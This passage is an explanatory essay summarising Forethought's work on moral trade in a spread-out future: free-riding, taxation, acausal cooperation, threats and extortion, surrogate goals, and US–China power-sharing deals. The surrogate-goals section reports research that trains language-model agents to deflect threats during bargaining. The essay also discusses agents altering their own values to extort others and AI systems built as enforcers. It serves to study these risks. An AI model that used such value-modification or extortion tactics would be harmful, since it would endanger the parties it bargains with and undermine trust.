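A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove the temptation to free-ride, but a single refusal would block it. The contract could instead take effect once 90% have signed. Assuming people decide simultaneously, Forethought calculates that this version would succeed about a third of the time if 1,000 people each valued consensium 1% as much as self-simulations. With 100 million people who valued it 0.1% as much, the contract would succeed 99% of the time. If they valued it only 0.001% as much, the chance would fall to 0.001%,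 even though success would bring each person a benefit worth $900 for a payment of $1.

Paying people a small bonus for signing a contract that fails would help only slightly, because people would still hope others would fund the good without them. Superintelligence might even make free-riding easier, because someone who expects a deal could alter their own mind to stop caring about consensium, and the organisers would then have no reason to include them. The organisers could promise in advance to make the deal depend on the participation of everyone who had ever cared about consensium, but people might race to change themselves before the promise was made.

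For these reasons, Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill favour a government that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods they vote for. They recognise that such a government would also tax people who place no value on those goods, and might not fund what a minority wants. This differs greatly from voluntary trade, and it works only if the government can collect taxes from the owners of distant galaxies.

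Taxation solves the problem of free-riding, but the result also depends on what people's preferences are like. Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill discuss several cases in which it weakens or fails:

- Some people may spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. Acting together makes consensium cheaper, but these people wouldn't spend any more on it. Many people seem to behave this way now, since they rarely give more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought.
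- Selfish wants may have a fixed limit. Suppose each person wants exactly one unit for themselves before anything else, and total resources are 1,000 units. A dictator would spend 999 units on consensium. If 100 people shared the resources and still put their own unit first, they would spend 900 even when acting together.
- People may have no values in common, in which case there is nothing for them to fund together.

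Spreading power among people who have no way to act together can also backfire. If selfish goods have diminishing returns, satisfying many people takes more resources than satisfying one dictator, so they may spend less on shared goods than the dictator would.

People might also coordinate on the wrong thing. A nationalist who values benefits to their nation 100 times as much as consensium would get more of what they value by joining a billion fellow nationalists than by joining ten billion people worldwide. A group might pay for excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which would be worse than if its members spent the money on themselves. Even a worldwide agreement could favour human-like minds when other minds would benefit more from the same resources.

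An acausal version doesn't need a government. If the universe is large enough, it may contain enormous numbers of beings whose decisions closely resemble one's own. Evidential decision theory counts what a choice indicates as well as what it causes, so under this theory, choosing consensium is good evidence that they will choose it too. This would remove the incentive to free-ride and could persuade even a dictator. MacAskill says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the idea makes him more optimistic, but he wouldn't put much weight on premises this controversial. He also worries that such different beings might agree only on things that are useful for almost any goal, such as knowledge and survival.

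### Whether morally motivated people would agree

Altruists may not split into rival camps if they all want to do whatever is in fact best and are unsure what that is. Agreement theorems, which are results about when rational people can go on disagreeing, suggest that their moral beliefs should move closer together as they share what they know. They would then want similar futures, whichever moral view is correct, so the 10-in-N calculation might not need to divide their share between many factions.

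The reply doesn't apply to people who want some particular thing regardless of whether it is best. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing more information won't remove the conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today are more like this, and would either reject the idea of open-ended moral reflection or doubt that it could change their views.

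Agreement theorems also usually assume that people begin with the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Moral disagreement may go deeper, because people differ over how much weight to give their intuitions relative to a theory's simplicity. Pooling evidence is therefore most promising if moral realism is true and the arguments for the correct view are strong enough to persuade people with very different starting points. Even then, reaching agreement would take time, and MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Against Maxipok* that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in this century, possibly before altruists have had a chance to agree.

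## Checking for threats, concentrated power and bans

The trades described so far leave each party better off by its own standards, but the binding contracts that make them possible could also make threats more effective. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She commits to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives her the resources or lets the animals suffer, he would probably prefer a world without Alice.

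In Ord's example of moral trade, Victoria gives money to poverty relief so that Paul will stop eating meat. Paul already ate meat because it was convenient. If he had started only to get a donation out of her, he would have been making a threat. Whether his eating meat is a threat depends on how he would have behaved if nobody could pay him to stop.

### What threats would cost

Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest perfectly. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce nothing good and one because they produce something bad. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the total is 99 minus 100, so the future is worse than nothing. The table shows the results for larger shares, with 100% as the best possible future.

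| Resources spent on executed threats | Bads weigh the same as goods | Bads weigh 10 times as much | Bads weigh 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 89% | −1% |
| 5% | 90% | 45% | −405% |
| 10% | 80% | −10% | −910% |

Bads could weigh more than goods because suffering matters more than happiness, or because terrible things take fewer resources to produce than the goods that would compensate for them. In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill gives bads about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. At 10 times, the future stops being mostly-great once executed threats take up about 4.5% of resources. These are worst-case figures, which apply if each threat does as much harm as its resources allow.

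Threats can also make trade turn out worse even when nobody carries them out. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion without gaining any from it. They may also be easier to extort, because someone who cares about every animal in the universe has more to lose than someone who cares only about their own galaxy.

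Satiable owners would sell their spare galaxies for any noticeable benefit, but they would also give them up to avoid a small harm. Extortionists could therefore take the galaxies that, according to the trade argument, altruists would buy.

### Why a law against threats is hard to write

Most legal systems already restrict threats. Threatening to commit a crime is often itself a crime, and duress can void a contract. But Bob can lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if this distresses her. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that legal systems allow some value-destroying threats, and they suspect that an objective line would be very difficult to draw.

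One difficulty is that a court would have to know what Alice would have done if Bob couldn't pay. Will MacAskill points out that groups might modify their own values to make threats. If Alice makes herself enjoy mistreating animals, her offer to stop for a price will look like an ordinary trade.

Lawmakers could avoid the question of motive by banning the harm itself. They would then have to agree on what counts as harm, and people who don't care about animals have little reason to give up a source of leverage. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept a system that reliably prevents such threats, or that such a system would be stable. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public writing exists on the subject, partly because people who learn about threats can become more likely to use them.

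### Making threats harmless

Surrogate goals are a proposed way to limit the damage from threats that people carry out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, an overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and makes herself care as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as about staying alive. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he has only made a harmless sphere, and she is still alive. People can't easily change their goals like this, so the idea is more realistic for AI systems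 that negotiate on their behalf.

The method doesn't stop extortion. Ideally, the AI system gives in as often as it did before, so its owner loses just as many resources. If a change made threats less profitable, threateners might punish it by targeting what the owner really cares about, so Baumann wants threats to stay equally profitable.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to build this behaviour into language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and tested whether a model would respond the same way to both. Training the model on examples worked much better than simply instructing it. So did a three-step method in which the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in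 a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

The experiment tested how the threatened side responds, but not which target a threatener would choose. If the agent cares equally about both targets, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if a threatener doesn't notice the surrogate goal.

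Threateners also have to believe that the surrogate goal is real. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually infer what others want from how they behave. An agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres won't seem to care about them if it never spends anything on preventing them, but doing so wastes resources. Making an AI system's goals visible to everyone might solve this.

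In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk identifies further problems with surrogate goals. These goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that expects conflict to be harmless might also demand more, and the other side might then refuse to cooperate with the scheme.

### Verdicts for each kind of moral view

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future on different moral views. In the table, "bounded" means bounded with a low limit. "Weighed jointly" means subtracting bads from goods before applying that limit. The middle column assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

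| If the correct view is | Mostly-great future with executed threats? | Without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, weighed jointly, bads not very heavy | Likely | Yes |
| Bounded, weighed jointly, bads heavy | Unlikely | Yes |
| Bounded, weighed separately, with a lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper one | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at best | Yes |
| Bounded, weighed separately, with no lower limit or a very distant one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | Yes |
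| Unbounded (linear), bads not heavy | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others | No |
| Unbounded (linear), bads heavy | Unlikely | No |

In the first row, a civilisation spread across 20 billion galaxies produces far more good than it needs to approach the limit, so losing 2% of the total to threats barely matters.

The second row is more precarious. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods and threats take 0.98% of resources, the surplus of good is still worth about 200 million galaxies, enough for a nearly perfect score, but if threats take 1%, the bads outweigh the goods.

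When people weigh goods and bads separately, extra goods can't compensate for bads once the value of goods has reached its limit. If the disvalue of bads has a limit of the same size, a huge civilisation reaches both limits and they cancel out. If it has no limit, bads keep adding up after extra goods stop adding value, so the total is probably negative.

On linear views, threats do limited damage if bads don't weigh heavily, and the main problem is still competition from other linear buyers. If bads do weigh heavily, losses from threats are a further problem.

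According to Forethought, only the linear views still fall short if no threats are executed. This seems too optimistic for the views that weigh goods and bads separately, because on those views a single bad star system can be too much. One star in 10²² is the same share as roughly four millionths of a cent out of the world's current wealth of about $400 trillion. People might cause that much harm through cruelty, carelessness or excessive punishment without threatening anyone. Holders of these views need few resources for the goods they want, so they could spend the rest on paying others not to cause harm, but they would have to pay almost everyone.

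James Brobin criticises the series for leaving out futures with negative value. Its toy model multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so the result can never be negative. Yet humanity might spread wild animals that suffer through space, or deny moral consideration to digital minds. If so, increasing humanity's power could do harm.

Moorhouse answered a similar point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he and MacAskill thought them very unlikely or worth ignoring. The table of verdicts allows for negative futures, so the criticism applies mainly to the toy model and to MacAskill's estimate that a surviving future would have 5–10% of its potential value. If that figure is 10% when negative futures are left out, a 9% chance of a future as bad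 as the best one is good would cancel nearly all of it. If the bad future were ten times as bad, a 1% chance would be enough.

### When few people hold power

Trade can't help the correct moral view if nobody in power holds it. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds it and the people in power are a random sample of humanity. The chance that at least one ruler holds it is about 1% with ten rulers and 63% with 1,000. A lone holder would start with a larger share of resources among ten rulers than among 1,000. But if everyone else's values are satiable, even a tiny share may be enough to trade for nearly everything, so having someone in power who holds the correct view matters more than how large a share they start with.

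In the Forethought paper on early agreements, Moorhouse proposes a deal between the US and China that could prevent the most extreme concentration. He supposes that each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If both governments value resources logarithmically, like the seller in the earlier insurance example, each would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both 50 times as much.

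The result depends on governments valuing resources logarithmically. A government that values them linearly would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and turn down an equal split. The odds matter too, as they do in the private insurance deals discussed earlier. Both sides prefer an even split to the gamble only if the US's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. At even odds, 9,800 units remain after each side gets the minimum it would accept, but if the US has a 99% chance, only 879 remain. Moorhouse shows that this surplus shrinks on average as the two sides learn more, so they gain most by agreeing early.

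Enforcement is harder than in a private deal because no court has power over both countries. Moorhouse considers several methods:

- **Growing in step.** Each side watches the other and retaliates against small violations, as the US and the Soviet Union monitored each other under nuclear arms treaties. This fails if one side can secretly build the technology it needs to take over.
- **Renegotiating in stages.** The first agreement might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years. But whichever side is stronger when it expires can demand better terms, and both may race to be in that position.
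- **Binding themselves with AI.** Each country could install AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement. The other country would have to verify that these systems really work that way.
- **Building a joint enforcer.** The two countries could create an AI-controlled military strong enough to punish either of them. It would have to be impossible to capture or tamper with, and leaders may not trust something so unfamiliar.

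Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether such a deal could hold, but more hopeful than not. Even if it did, it would include only two governments, so the range of moral views with real power would depend on how each government shared its half. The two governments could also still threaten each other, and the commitment devices that enforce the deal could make those threats more credible.

### Bans and bargaining rules

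Even if many people share power, a majority could ban something that a minority prizes but the majority doesn't especially value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with most rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelics. For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, these laws arguably prohibit some of the best things a person could buy.

A similar ban in space could undo the gains from trade. Suppose utilitarians buy almost every galaxy, but the law forbids the kind of mind they consider best. If the best legal alternative is a tenth as good, they get 10% of what they hoped for. They could offer to pay the majority to lift the ban, but that may count as illegal vote-buying.

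Moorhouse suggests letting people trade future resources while restricting uses that others see as seriously harmful or wrong. This would help against threats like Alice's. But a majority could regard the utilitarians' favourite minds as seriously wrong, so the same rule might prohibit the best use of the galaxies.

Voting procedures can cause other problems. People may vote to show loyalty to a group instead of considering the reasons for a decision. A procedure that tries to give everyone what they want can also reach a different result from one that combines everyone's best guesses about what is right.

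The timing of a decision also matters. Nash bargaining, a standard model in economics, picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose a utilitarian and a neighbour are dividing 100 galaxies, and both get nothing if they can't agree. If the neighbour's value is x/(x + 1), where x is the number of galaxies they receive, the neighbour gets about 9 galaxies and the utilitarian gets 91. If they wait until the neighbour's value has become linear in x, each gets 50.

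Threats can change the result further. If the neighbour can, without losing anything, do harm that the utilitarian considers as bad as losing 40 galaxies, the split between two linear parties becomes 70 to 30 in the neighbour's favour. The utilitarian loses 20 galaxies even though nobody carries out the threat.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see another advantage in deciding early. People don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they can't work out whether a process for settling disagreements favours them. That may make them more willing to accept a fair one.

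### What to do about it

Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, because most of the moral views in the table are sensitive to them. It also recommends devoting a small share of resources to easily satiable views. Setting aside 1% of the galaxies would lower the future's value on a linear view by about one percentage point, and could achieve nearly all the possible value on several satiable views. This wouldn't satisfy people who weigh goods and bads separately if terrible things were happening elsewhere.

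Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests practical measures such as preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives and improving space governance and collective decision-making. These aims can conflict. Spreading power creates more groups that could threaten one another, but an authority strong enough to stop every threat might itself become an autocracy.

A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* questioned whether people should aim for a mostly-great future at all. The series compares reaching one to sailing to a small island, and its analysis suggests that humanity will probably miss. The commenter would rather make society better at moving towards good outcomes. Humanity might then settle for a very good future that is easier to reach and more resilient.

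Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy is misleading in some ways, since a voyage can go well or badly whether or not it reaches the island. He said nobody should simply do whatever maximises the chance of a great future, because that might mean giving one group enormous power and hoping it makes the right decisions. He treats increasing the chance of a great future as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and he doesn't think the action with the highest expected value is always right.

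He also hopes that both approaches will recommend similar actions, such as opposing concentrated power. The commenter replied that the two sometimes conflict, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus's argument that the nearest improvement can lead away from the best outcome. A broad ban on uses of space that most people find repugnant might be such a case, because it could prevent some terrible futures but also rule out the best ones.
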